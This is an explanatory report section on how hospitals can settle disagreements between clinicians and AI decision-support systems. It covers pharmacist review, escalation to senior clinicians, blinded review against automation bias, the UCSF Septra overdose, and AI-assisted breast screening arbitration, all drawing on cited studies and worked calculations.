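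In another part of the experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The models' accuracy barely changed, and GPT-5 remained slightly underconfident. The researchers conclude that the models are largely insensitive to missing clinical information. This result is weak evidence for that, because the warnings did not remove any details from the questions, so a model may have been right to ignore them. A stronger test would delete a relevant fact, such as the patient's kidney function, and check whether confidence fell.

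Clinicians don't reliably catch harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice when the clinician pressed a button. The advice included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 records, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them (58%). When the clinician's own notes contained a risk, the advice led the clinician to remove or reduce it in 118 records, but the risk remained in 548. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

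Suppose a child weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds, and a nurse enters the weight as 44 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the right dose of paracetamol is 300 milligrams, but the AI system calculates 660. The doctor orders 300, and the system warns with 98% confidence that the dose is too low. Its calculation is correct for the recorded weight, so its confidence doesn't reflect the error in that weight. Giving the larger dose for several days could damage the child's liver.

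If the doctor is confident and keeps the original order, the graded procedure sends the dispute to a pharmacist. The review will help only if the pharmacist questions the recorded weight, since repeating the calculation would give the same wrong answer. If the doctor is unsure and accepts the advice, the disagreement ends and nobody reviews the larger dose. The software should therefore compare the final order with the doctor's saved first choice and require a pharmacist's check whenever AI advice has led to a potentially more dangerous order, even if the system is highly confident. Under a separate rule, the software could compare the recorded weight with the child's age and prompt staff to weigh the child again if the two don't fit.

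The random checks of undisputed orders described earlier can also show whether high confidence is justified. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen high-confidence recommendations and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If they find 18 errors, about 6% are wrong, and a stated confidence of 98% is too high. The hospital should run these checks separately for different kinds of orders and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model.

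## Review by a pharmacist

The graded procedure sends more kinds of dispute to a pharmacist than to anyone else. Pharmacists already check most hospital drug orders, and a doctor can usually reach one faster than a senior colleague. But pharmacists work largely from the same record as the AI system, so an error in the record can mislead both.

### What a pharmacist can and cannot see

*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* (Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) lists what a Mayo Clinic team thought a review of ten common drugs should cover, including the dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicate drugs and interactions. An order-checking system can check most of these too. A pharmacist can also consider them together and propose another drug.

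Suppose a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an 85-year-old woman who takes warfarin and has a simple urinary infection. She weighs 48 kilograms. Her blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, which is close enough to normal that the doctor might not notice it. The pharmacist puts these figures into the Cockcroft-Gault formula, a standard estimate of how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

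(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine) = 55 × 48 × 0.85 / 86.4 ≈ 26

The factor of 0.85 applies to women. At a clearance between 15 and 30, the antibiotic's label recommends half the usual dose, so the order has a dosing problem as well as an interaction. The patient's weak kidneys also rule out nitrofurantoin, a common alternative. The pharmacist might suggest a reduced dose of cefalexin, which usually affects warfarin less. A system that checked only for interactions would have missed the dosing problem and would not have suggested an alternative.

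Pharmacists may also know things that the doctor doesn't. For example, a community pharmacist can see that the woman last collected her warfarin four months ago, and ask whether she still takes it.

Pharmacists seldom see hospital patients in person, and the order may not explain why the doctor chose the drug. In *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness*, a pharmacist at an Israeli hospital remotely reviewed orders for a seven-bed children's intensive care unit. The pharmacist could open the patients' records, but the unit's senior physicians decided whether to accept each recommendation. Community pharmacists in *Moral dilemmas of community pharmacists* felt at a disadvantage in disputes with physicians because they knew too little about the patient's condition. They also suspected that the physicians had not really considered their suggestions.

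A pharmacist is therefore a good reviewer for disputes about a dose, a drug interaction or the choice between similar drugs, but a weaker one for disputes about the diagnosis. In the case of the small clot in the lung, a pharmacist could tell Dr Parker which blood thinner suits a patient with kidney disease, but Dr Parker would need to ask another doctor whether the clot needs treatment at all.

### Querying the prescriber

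In *Conflict Management*, Nery advises pharmacists to collect objective facts before questioning an order. For the woman with the urinary infection, these would include her latest clotting result, her kidney function and the diagnosis, if recorded.

The pharmacist then contacts the doctor. In *Addressing Disrespectful Behaviors and Creating a Respectful, Healthy Workplace* (2022), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends a standard format for such conversations. One format is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). The pharmacist would explain that the doctor has ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin, that the patient's kidneys are weak, that the usual dose could cause a serious bleed, and that cefalexin would probably be safer. The pharmacist should also ask what the antibiotic is for, since the answer could change the recommendation.

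If the doctor replies that the patient has Pneumocystis pneumonia and agrees to adjust the dose and check her clotting daily, the pharmacist has a reason to approve the order. However, *Staffers often dismissed when they voice safety concerns* lists answers that ISMP says staff should never accept, such as "This is a special case" and "The attending told me to order it that way." Neither contains a fact that the pharmacist can check, and neither does "The AI recommended it", which hospitals could add to the list.

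### When the prescriber insists

KevinMD's opinion piece *The cost of ignoring pharmacist clinical judgment in health care* (2026) describes a patient with kidney failure whose doctor refuses to reduce a dose. The pharmacist can dispense the drug, which may harm the patient, or refuse and risk a complaint from the doctor. The piece argues that the health system has no standard process for such a disagreement and gives nobody clear authority to settle it.

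Hospitals can adopt the two-challenge rule from ISMP's guidance, under which the pharmacist raises the concern twice with the same person. If that fails, the matter goes automatically to at least one other person outside the usual chain of command before anyone makes a final decision. Because the referral is automatic, the pharmacist doesn't have to choose between dropping the concern and appearing to report a colleague.

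Nery shows a different route, from the prescriber to the chief resident, the fellow (a doctor in specialist training), the attending physician, the department chair and finally the medical director. The pharmacist would know whom to call, but the process could take hours at night, and the attending physician may have given the disputed instruction. A hospital could shorten the route by letting the pharmacist go straight to the attending physician, or to a designated on-call doctor from another department if the attending physician is part of the dispute.

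The patient still needs care while these calls go on. ISMP suggests that staff at an impasse accept the most conservative and safest option under consideration until they have more information. For the urinary infection, that probably means a different antibiotic. For Pneumocystis pneumonia, it means starting the drug and monitoring the patient closely, even though withholding the drug might look more conservative. The rule works only if staff compare the danger of giving the drug with the danger of withholding it. If the patient needs immediate attention, ISMP advises calling a rapid response team, the group hospitals send to patients who suddenly get worse.

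A pharmacist who still believes the order is dangerous can refuse to release the drug. Refusal prevents the feared harm but leaves the illness untreated, so the pharmacist should tell the doctor and nurse at once, record the reason, and make sure someone has taken over the decision.

Some hospitals have given pharmacists the final say on certain orders. Drug Topics' *When pharmacists have final say drug orders* describes one that tried this in its trauma unit in the mid-1990s and later voted to extend it to the whole hospital, starting with drugs for infections. The policy applied to high-risk drugs and was aimed at doctors in training. Their attending physicians supported it. An official of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists said that pharmacists often review residents' prescriptions but can seldom veto them.

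The Shanghai hospital did the opposite and let physicians overrule the pharmacist by writing down a reason. Tang and colleagues report that pharmacists disapproved 220 of the prescriptions that reached them. Physicians accepted the disapproval in 160 cases and rejected it in 60, and the hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions. Nobody checked whether the physicians' reasons were good. A hospital that wanted a real second review would send such disputes to a third person, which in Shanghai would have added little more than one case a week.

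Pharmacists took part in only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged cases. In 295 of these, they did not answer within the 30 seconds the system allowed. That is enough time to recognise a familiar false alarm, but hardly enough to open a patient's record, let alone telephone the doctor. A hospital shouldn't count the lack of an answer in so short a time as a review.

### The overdose at UCSF

On the evening of 26 July 2013, a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco's children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times the intended dose of Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reports that he had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. Early the next morning, he complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. He had a seizure but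 survived.

The boy should have received one tablet containing 160 milligrams of trimethoprim. The doctor entered 160, but the software treated it as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It multiplied 160 by the boy's weight of about 38.5 kilograms and produced an order for about 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ tablets.

The hospital had several checks that could have caught the mistake:

| Check | What happened |
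|---|---|
| Dose alert to the doctor | The doctor dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review | The pharmacist dismissed the alert and approved the order |
| Dispensing robot | The robot collected 38½ tablets |
| Nurse's own judgement | The nurse thought the dose seemed high but did not ask a colleague |
| Barcode scan | The scan confirmed the dose in the order |

A pharmacist had to review every order after the doctor signed it electronically and before it reached the nurse, according to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter from *The Digital Doctor* (O'Reilly). But the software warned so often that clinicians frequently overrode it, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) explains. The doctor and the pharmacist had both learned this habit from the same alerts, and each could assume that the other had looked carefully.

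The later checks compared the tablets with the order, but the order was wrong. In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), the nurse considers asking the head nurse, who is busy, and scans the barcode instead. The scan confirms that the order calls for 39 tablets. It could have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not an error in the number of tablets ordered.

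The robot had also removed an unintended safeguard, counting tablets by hand. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) suggests that a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets would probably have questioned them. At UCSF, technicians only sorted the robot's packages by destination, according to the hospital's pharmacist, whom the technology blog Rough Type quotes.

A pharmacist's review catches more errors when it is independent of the doctor's. Suppose doctors catch 90 of 100 dangerous doses after a warning. If pharmacists independently catch 90% of the rest, one dangerous dose reaches a patient. If they catch only 40% of the rest, because they see the same warning and have the same habits as the doctors, six reach patients. A second check that only compares the drug with the order, as a barcode scan does, catches none of the 10.

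A review can also fail when the alert works. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who took 0.0625 milligrams of digoxin, a heart drug, each day. When she moved to a rehabilitation facility, her transfer list gave the dose as 0.625 milligrams. The admitting doctor correctly converted this to 625 micrograms, the unit the facility's software used. The software warned the pharmacist that the dose was above the daily maximum. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and the patient died.

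In both cases, the pharmacist needed evidence from outside the order. For a disputed dose, the pharmacist should work out the right amount from the diagnosis, the patient's weight and the kidney function before looking at the doctor's or the AI system's figure. If the weight or the home dose matters, someone should weigh the patient again or read the label on the medicine from home. Software can help by showing the dose as a number of tablets, because an error is easier to notice in 38½ tablets than in 6,160 milligrams.

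*Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a Chinese hospital where two pharmacists review orders. One checks whether the software's warnings are correct before an order reaches the nurses. The other checks every order at dispensing, including those that raised no warning. The second pharmacist can catch errors the software missed, but would add much less if they relied on the first pharmacist's approval.

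### Pharmacists with AI advice

Pharmacists increasingly have AI tools of their own, which can help them or make their review less independent. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one such tool with 30 American pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the match. The task was a dispensing check, so they did not judge whether the drug suited the patient.

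Each pharmacist did 100 of these mock tasks alone and 100 with AI advice, in random order. Half of the pharmacists used a "black-box" version, which showed only whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The others used an "uncertainty-aware" version, which added a chart of the probabilities the AI system assigned to different drugs.

The system normally identified 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose tasks on which it identified only 79%, so that the pharmacists would meet enough errors. In three further tasks, it misidentified the pill but still correctly advised rejection. Its advice was therefore right in 82 of the 100 tasks. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision:

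| AI advice | Tasks | No AI | Black-box AI | Uncertainty-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly rejects a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Correctly accepts the right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly accepts a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly rejects the right drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures without AI cover all wrong drugs and all right drugs, so each figure appears twice. Across all tasks, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time when working alone, 93.1% with the uncertainty-aware version and 94.2% with the black-box version.

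Good advice helped pharmacists catch wrong drugs, and bad advice led them to reject drugs they would otherwise have accepted. The researchers also conclude that showing uncertainty protects against advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such tasks, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions, and the scores of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions.

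The probability chart seems to have made pharmacists more cautious in general. When the AI system correctly accepted a bottle, pharmacists who saw the chart still rejected it 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the black-box group. These extra rejections may be acceptable when a second look takes seconds, but a pharmacist who doubts a disputed order usually has to telephone a doctor.

Pharmacists with the chart were also faster than those with the black-box version. Both groups were slowest when the AI system rejected the right drug, taking 7.6 seconds with the chart and 9.3 without it. A wrong objection therefore took up time even when the pharmacist recognized the error.

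Language models could influence a pharmacist more strongly, because they can review the order itself and generate arguments for their conclusions. In the earlier test on 213 past prescriptions, roughly one in five of a language model's flags was wrong. A pharmacist using such a model would have to recognise the wrong flags even though each came with a plausible explanation. If pharmacists enter their own opinion first, the model may also repeat it in a way that looks like confirmation, as happened to the physicians in the GPT-4 trial. The hospital should therefore keep the pharmacist's opinion out of the model's input.

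### Automated review at the Mayo Clinic

Pharmacists would have more time for disputes if software cleared routine orders. Ojha and colleagues tested this idea with software that used fixed rules rather than machine learning. Over five days in April 2022, it checked 13,404 orders at Mayo Clinic hospitals for ten common drugs, including paracetamol, laxatives and potassium chloride. Pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual, without seeing the software's results.

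| | Software passed the order | Software failed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Order changed, rejected or stopped | 105 | 166 |

Pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that the software passed. They approved 98.0% of all the orders, so software that passed everything would have scored almost as well. Pharmacists changed or stopped 2.8% of the orders that the software failed and 1.4% of those it passed, so it could only weakly distinguish the orders they approved from those they didn't.

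The researchers found no significant safety problem among the 105 orders that the software passed but the pharmacist or doctor then altered. The most common alterations were to the schedule (51), such as moving a stomach drug to before meals. Another 19 involved duplicate orders, where the software and the pharmacist each kept a different copy. In six cases, someone lowered a paracetamol dose from 1,000 to 650 milligrams, although both doses met the rules.

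The study treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, so it could not detect errors that the pharmacist and the software both missed. This matters because half the reviews took ten seconds or less, and pharmacists passed a quarter of the orders within four seconds. In that time, a pharmacist can confirm that an order looks normal but can't recalculate a dose from the patient's kidney function.

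Ojha and colleagues estimate that automatic approval would free 28.7 hours of pharmacists' time a week. They assumed that each review takes ten seconds, the median, so their estimate is probably too low because some reviews took much longer. American rules did not allow hospitals to sort inpatient orders this way at the time.

### How many disputes pharmacists can review

The order checker in the earlier calculation flagged 585 of 10,000 orders, of which 90 were wrong. A pharmacist who has to read the record, consult a reference and sometimes call the doctor might need four minutes for each flag. Reviewing all 585 would take 39 hours, about one pharmacist's working week, or 26 minutes for each of the 90 wrong orders. If a fifth of the flags needed another ten minutes of calls and waiting, the total would be 58.5 hours.

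At the Singapore hospital group, the same checker would create about 26 hours of work a day, enough to fill the eight-hour shifts of more than three pharmacists. The Mayo software would not save enough time to offset this. It saved 28.7 hours by clearing roughly 10,000 routine orders, but reviewing the checker's flags from 10,000 orders takes 39 hours.

However, most flags do not need to reach a pharmacist. Suppose doctors revise 85 of the 585 flagged orders as soon as they see the warning, and half of the remaining 500 could cause only minor harm. A note or a written reason would be enough for those 250. The pharmacist would then review the other 250, which would take about 17 hours.

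The hospital could also make the checker more selective. A version that flagged 1% of sound orders instead of 5%, and caught 60% of wrong ones instead of 90%, would raise 159 flags and need fewer than 11 hours of review. It would also miss 40 wrong orders instead of 10, or about one more for every hour of pharmacists' time saved. The extra misses would outweigh the time saved for drugs like warfarin, but perhaps not for laxatives.

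A pharmacist also has to be available when disputes arise. The pharmacist who reviewed the Israeli intensive care unit's orders worked eight hours a day, five days a week, which covers less than a quarter of the week. A hospital with similar cover needs an on-call pharmacist for nights and weekends, or a rule that sends urgent disputes directly to a senior clinician.

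## Review by a senior clinician

Dr Parker and PE-TER disagree about whether the patient needs treatment at all, which a pharmacist can rarely settle. Another doctor can reread the scan, examine the patient's legs for signs of further clots, and ask how bad the earlier bleed was.

A hospital might therefore send a dispute to a senior clinician when the answer depends on the diagnosis or an examination, when the doctor and the pharmacist can't agree, or when a mistake could cause death or permanent harm. Some disputes need both reviewers. For the patient with Pneumocystis pneumonia, an infectious disease specialist can confirm that the antibiotic is necessary, and a pharmacist can work out how far to lower the warfarin dose.

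The reviewer needs recent experience with the disputed treatment and the authority to change the order, and should have had no part in writing it. Years of service alone are not enough, because a surgeon with 20 years' experience may know less about a heart drug than the pharmacist who raised the concern.

### How a nurse or junior doctor can object

Hospitals have a chain of command for staff who doubt an order. A nurse normally starts with the doctor who wrote it. If the answer doesn't resolve the concern, the nurse tells the charge nurse, who runs the shift, and then the nursing supervisor. They can take the concern to the attending physician (a consultant in Britain), who is in charge of the patient's care, and then to the head of the department and the chief medical officer. A junior doctor usually goes to a more senior trainee and then to the attending physician. The titles and the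 number of steps vary between hospitals.

The process can be slow. If it takes 15 minutes to reach and brief each of five people, the last hears about the dispute after 75 minutes. A hospital could set a limit of, say, ten minutes for each step, after which the caller may go to the next person without asking permission. When a patient is getting worse, staff should skip the chain and call the rapid response team.

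If a doctor dismisses an AI system's warning about a potentially fatal dose, nobody else may know that there was a disagreement, so the software has to notify a reviewer automatically. A junior doctor may also think that the AI system is right and the attending physician is wrong. Concerns usually go to the attending physician, so the junior doctor needs the name of a senior doctor outside the team.

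An alert can also set off treatment before any doctor has considered the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a case described by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

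Hart believes this averted a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. Some dialysis patients with sepsis do need fluid, and the woman's low blood pressure was dangerous, so refusing the fluids would not have been enough. She needed a doctor to examine her and choose a treatment, and one became involved only because they were within earshot. Hart would normally have taken the objection to the charge nurse next, but the charge nurse had given the instruction.

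A better rule would let a nurse who objects to such a treatment call the emergency physician directly, and require the physician to see the patient within a few minutes. Meanwhile, staff could do everything nobody disputes, such as measuring blood pressure, drawing blood and inserting a line. A later section covers the legal protection of nurses who refuse.

The physician should go to the bedside if possible. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that AI models will never have all the data that clinicians have, such as how patients walk and answer questions. A reviewer who reads only the record will miss the same things.

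### Sepsis doses in a simulated intensive care unit

A chain of command helps only if doctors ask for help when they need it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London studied this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They asked 38 intensive care doctors to each treat six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care unit.

The doctor examined a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and could question a researcher who played the nurse. The doctor then chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were already senior. Next, a screen showed the AI system's recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription and ask for help again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses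 if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs.

| | After a safe AI recommendation | After an unsafe AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the AI doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wants senior help or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
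| Average change in the doctor's noradrenaline dose | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

Doctors wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation. Those with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked more often than others (70% against 28%). The figures for noradrenaline suggest that some doctors moved partway towards an unsafe dose even when they would have stopped it. At some point, a reviewer should therefore see the dose the doctor chose before the AI system's recommendation appeared.

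Festor and colleagues state in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations. They include doctors who would not have stopped the unsafe doses but asked for a senior opinion, and they assume that the senior would most likely have rejected those doses. No senior reviewed anything in the simulation. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, doctors would have stopped about 63, asked for help with another 7, and let 6 through without asking.

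The assumption matters because doctors also asked for help with about 36 of the unsafe doses they wanted to stop. Suppose the senior reviewers had stopped 83% of unsafe doses, as the senior doctors in the study did, and always had the final say. They would have stopped about 6 of the 7 doses that the first doctor had let through, but allowed about 6 of the 36 that the first doctor had wanted to stop, so the total stopped would have stayed at about 63. Real colleagues would discuss the case, which might help. A hospital could also require both doctors to agree before anyone gives an extreme dose recommended by an AI system. Either doctor could then stop the dose, and the total stopped would rise to about 69, but they would also block more safe doses, which is dangerous if the patient needs treatment quickly.

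A reviewer also can't assume that a doctor who objects is right. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. If only 5% were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones, so only 13% of their objections would concern an unsafe dose. Some of the other objections might still be reasonable, because a safe dose isn't always the best one.

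Colleagues can also talk a doctor out of a correct objection. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor not to stop the AI doses. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision, but two junior doctors gave way and accepted an unsafe dose. These numbers are too small to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the person applying pressure might be the doctor's boss.

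The researchers also tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but not clearly more often at the explanations beside it, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. They also did not look at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. A doctor who escalates may therefore know that a dose looks wrong without having checked why, so the reviewer should check the patient's data instead of relying on the doctor's summary.

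The same 19 doctors differed widely before they saw any advice. Their fluid doses were on average 217 millilitres an hour away from the group's mean for the same patient. Two senior doctors would often choose different doses too, so a reviewer should give a range of acceptable doses. If the original order falls within that range, the reviewer has no reason to overrule it.

Unlike doctors in a real intensive care unit, the doctors in the simulation had no time pressure and made a single decision for each patient. In practice, intensive care doctors also usually set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the drugs.

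### What cardiologists say they would do

Senior doctors also face AI systems that contradict them. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 61 British consultant cardiologists about two hypothetical cases. In one, the cardiologist had diagnosed coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, but an AI tool found none. In the other, the tool found disease that the cardiologist had not. In both cases, the most common response was to order more tests. Others said they would ask a colleague or recheck the patient's records, and a few would do nothing further.

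The cardiologists also stated how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% when they had diagnosed disease and 65% when they had not. These thresholds seem low. Suppose a cardiologist's 69% confidence is accurate, the AI tool is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. By the earlier formula for disagreements, the cardiologist is right in only 36% of the cases in which the tool contradicts them, so taking no further action at that level of confidence would usually be a mistake.

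Cardiologists who trusted AI more set a higher threshold for ignoring it when they had diagnosed disease themselves. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a threshold almost 8 percentage points higher. Years of experience made no significant difference to the threshold.

The survey recorded what cardiologists expect to do about a diagnosis, and they might act differently on a busy ward or when the dispute is about a drug. More tests can also do harm. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that if AI raised the false positive rate by one percentage point across the 61,000 heart stress scans done in Britain each year, about 610 more people would have unnecessary investigations, costing roughly £1.4 million. A reviewer should request a further test only if its result could change the order and will arrive in time to do so.

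They also analysed a trial in which an AI system read such scans. It rejected 222 of 854 because of poor image quality, while cardiologists considered 10 inconclusive. The AI system and the cardiologists disagreed in 113 of the 625 cases (18%) where both gave a definite reading. In 77 of these, the cardiologist saw signs of disease and the AI system rated the risk low. Disagreement was more common among patients with diabetes or known coronary disease, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. If the link is real, the disputes that reach a senior cardiologist will involve more complicated patients than average.

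### Whether the reviewer should see the AI system's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Seniority reduces it only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

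Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

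Physicians with error-free advice chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The two groups' diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, an adjusted gap of 14.0 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where neither received errors, the flawed-advice group was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did.

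The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. In the earlier trial with a customised GPT-4, physicians who saw the AI analysis first did no worse than those who answered first, and did somewhat better on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, a reviewer has a different job from the doctor who writes the order. The hospital already has that doctor's opinion and the AI system's, so a third opinion adds little if it merely copies one of them.

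Suppose a doctor and a reviewer are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an AI system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The doctor and the AI system disagree on 260 of 1,000 orders. The doctor is right in 80 of the disputes and the AI system in 180.

| How the reviewer settles the 260 disputes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Judges every case independently | 208 (80%) |
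| Accepts the AI system's answer automatically in half of the cases and judges the rest | 194 (75%) |
| Accepts the doctor's answer automatically in half of the cases and judges the rest | 144 (55%) |

Always following the AI system would be right in 69% of these disputes. A reviewer who often defers to the doctor does worse than that, so the reviewer should form an opinion without seeing either answer.

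Evidence from breast screening supports hiding the doctor's answer too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that when a second reader can see the first reader's opinion, the two agree more often if the first reader is more experienced and less often if the second reader is. This is a reason to choose a reviewer who is senior to the doctor in the dispute, although the researchers saw no harm to the service from the lack of independence.

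It seems better to reveal which answer came from the AI system after the reviewer has formed an opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that another radiologist or an AI system had already marked. The reviewers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew who or what had made the marks and 13.6% when they did not. With the same information about whether the first reading was right, they were also about twice as likely to decide correctly when that reading came from the AI system, possibly in part because some of the system's errors were easy to recognise, such as marking harmless large specks of calcium. The reviewers could always see the marks, so the study did not test a fully blinded review.

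A blinded review of a disputed order could work as follows:

1. The software saves the doctor's order and the AI system's recommendation, with the reasons and the confidence for each.
2. The treating team starts interim care and sets a time by which it needs an answer.
3. Someone outside the dispute, such as the ward pharmacist, writes a neutral question. For Dr Parker's patient, this might be "What treatment, if any, should this patient receive for the clot tonight?" The question should not mention overriding PE-TER.
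4. The reviewer reads the scan, test results and history without seeing either proposal, and speaks to the patient.
5. The reviewer records an order, a range of acceptable alternatives, and a level of confidence.
6. The software reveals both proposals and labels their sources.
7. The reviewer keeps or changes the order and writes down why. The software saves both versions.
8. The reviewer tells the team what to do and when to reassess, or passes the case to a committee if still unsure.

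Dr Parker's reviewer might order an ultrasound of the leg veins, because a clot there would strengthen the case for anticoagulants. The reviewer might also write that monitoring alone is acceptable if the veins are clear. If PE-TER's explanation then cites a letter the reviewer missed about a previous clot, that would be a good reason to change the order, and a better one than a high confidence figure with no new facts.

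Accuracy figures and ratings from other language models can also help the reviewer judge the AI system's answer at the seventh step. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings would help less if all the models had read the same wrong weight in the patient's record.

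Blinding will often be incomplete. Even if the software withholds the doctor's notes, a reviewer who phones the ward will soon hear someone's opinion, and in an emergency there may be no time to hide anything. The physician who took over from Hart could still have asked for the blood pressure, kidney history and examination findings before asking what the alert had recommended. The studies that support blinding concern diagnoses and images, so a hospital that uses it for orders should compare reviewers' first and final answers to see whether blinding makes a difference.

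### Arbitration in breast screening

The closest well-tested procedure comes from breast screening. In Britain, two readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres send only the readers' disagreements to arbitration, while others send every proposed recall. An AI system can replace one reader. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* evaluated a version in which a second person reads the mammogram only if the first reader and the AI system disagree. This is much like the rule that would require a second physician.

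*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested AI with arbitration on past mammograms from two London centres. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 women, whose later records showed who had developed cancer within 39 months. It compared the two original readers with the first reader paired with an AI system made by Google, some of whose staff took part in the study. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, carried out 8,732 arbitrations.

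| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Arbitrations at the centre that reviews only disagreements | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations at the centre that reviews every recall | 2,558 | 3,125 |

The share of cancers found looks low because the total includes cancers that appeared only after the screening. The combination with AI was at least about as accurate as two human readers on both measures. Replacing a reader with AI also cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, although arbitrations more than doubled at the first centre. The number of disputes that reach senior review at a hospital will probably depend heavily on its rules for referring them.

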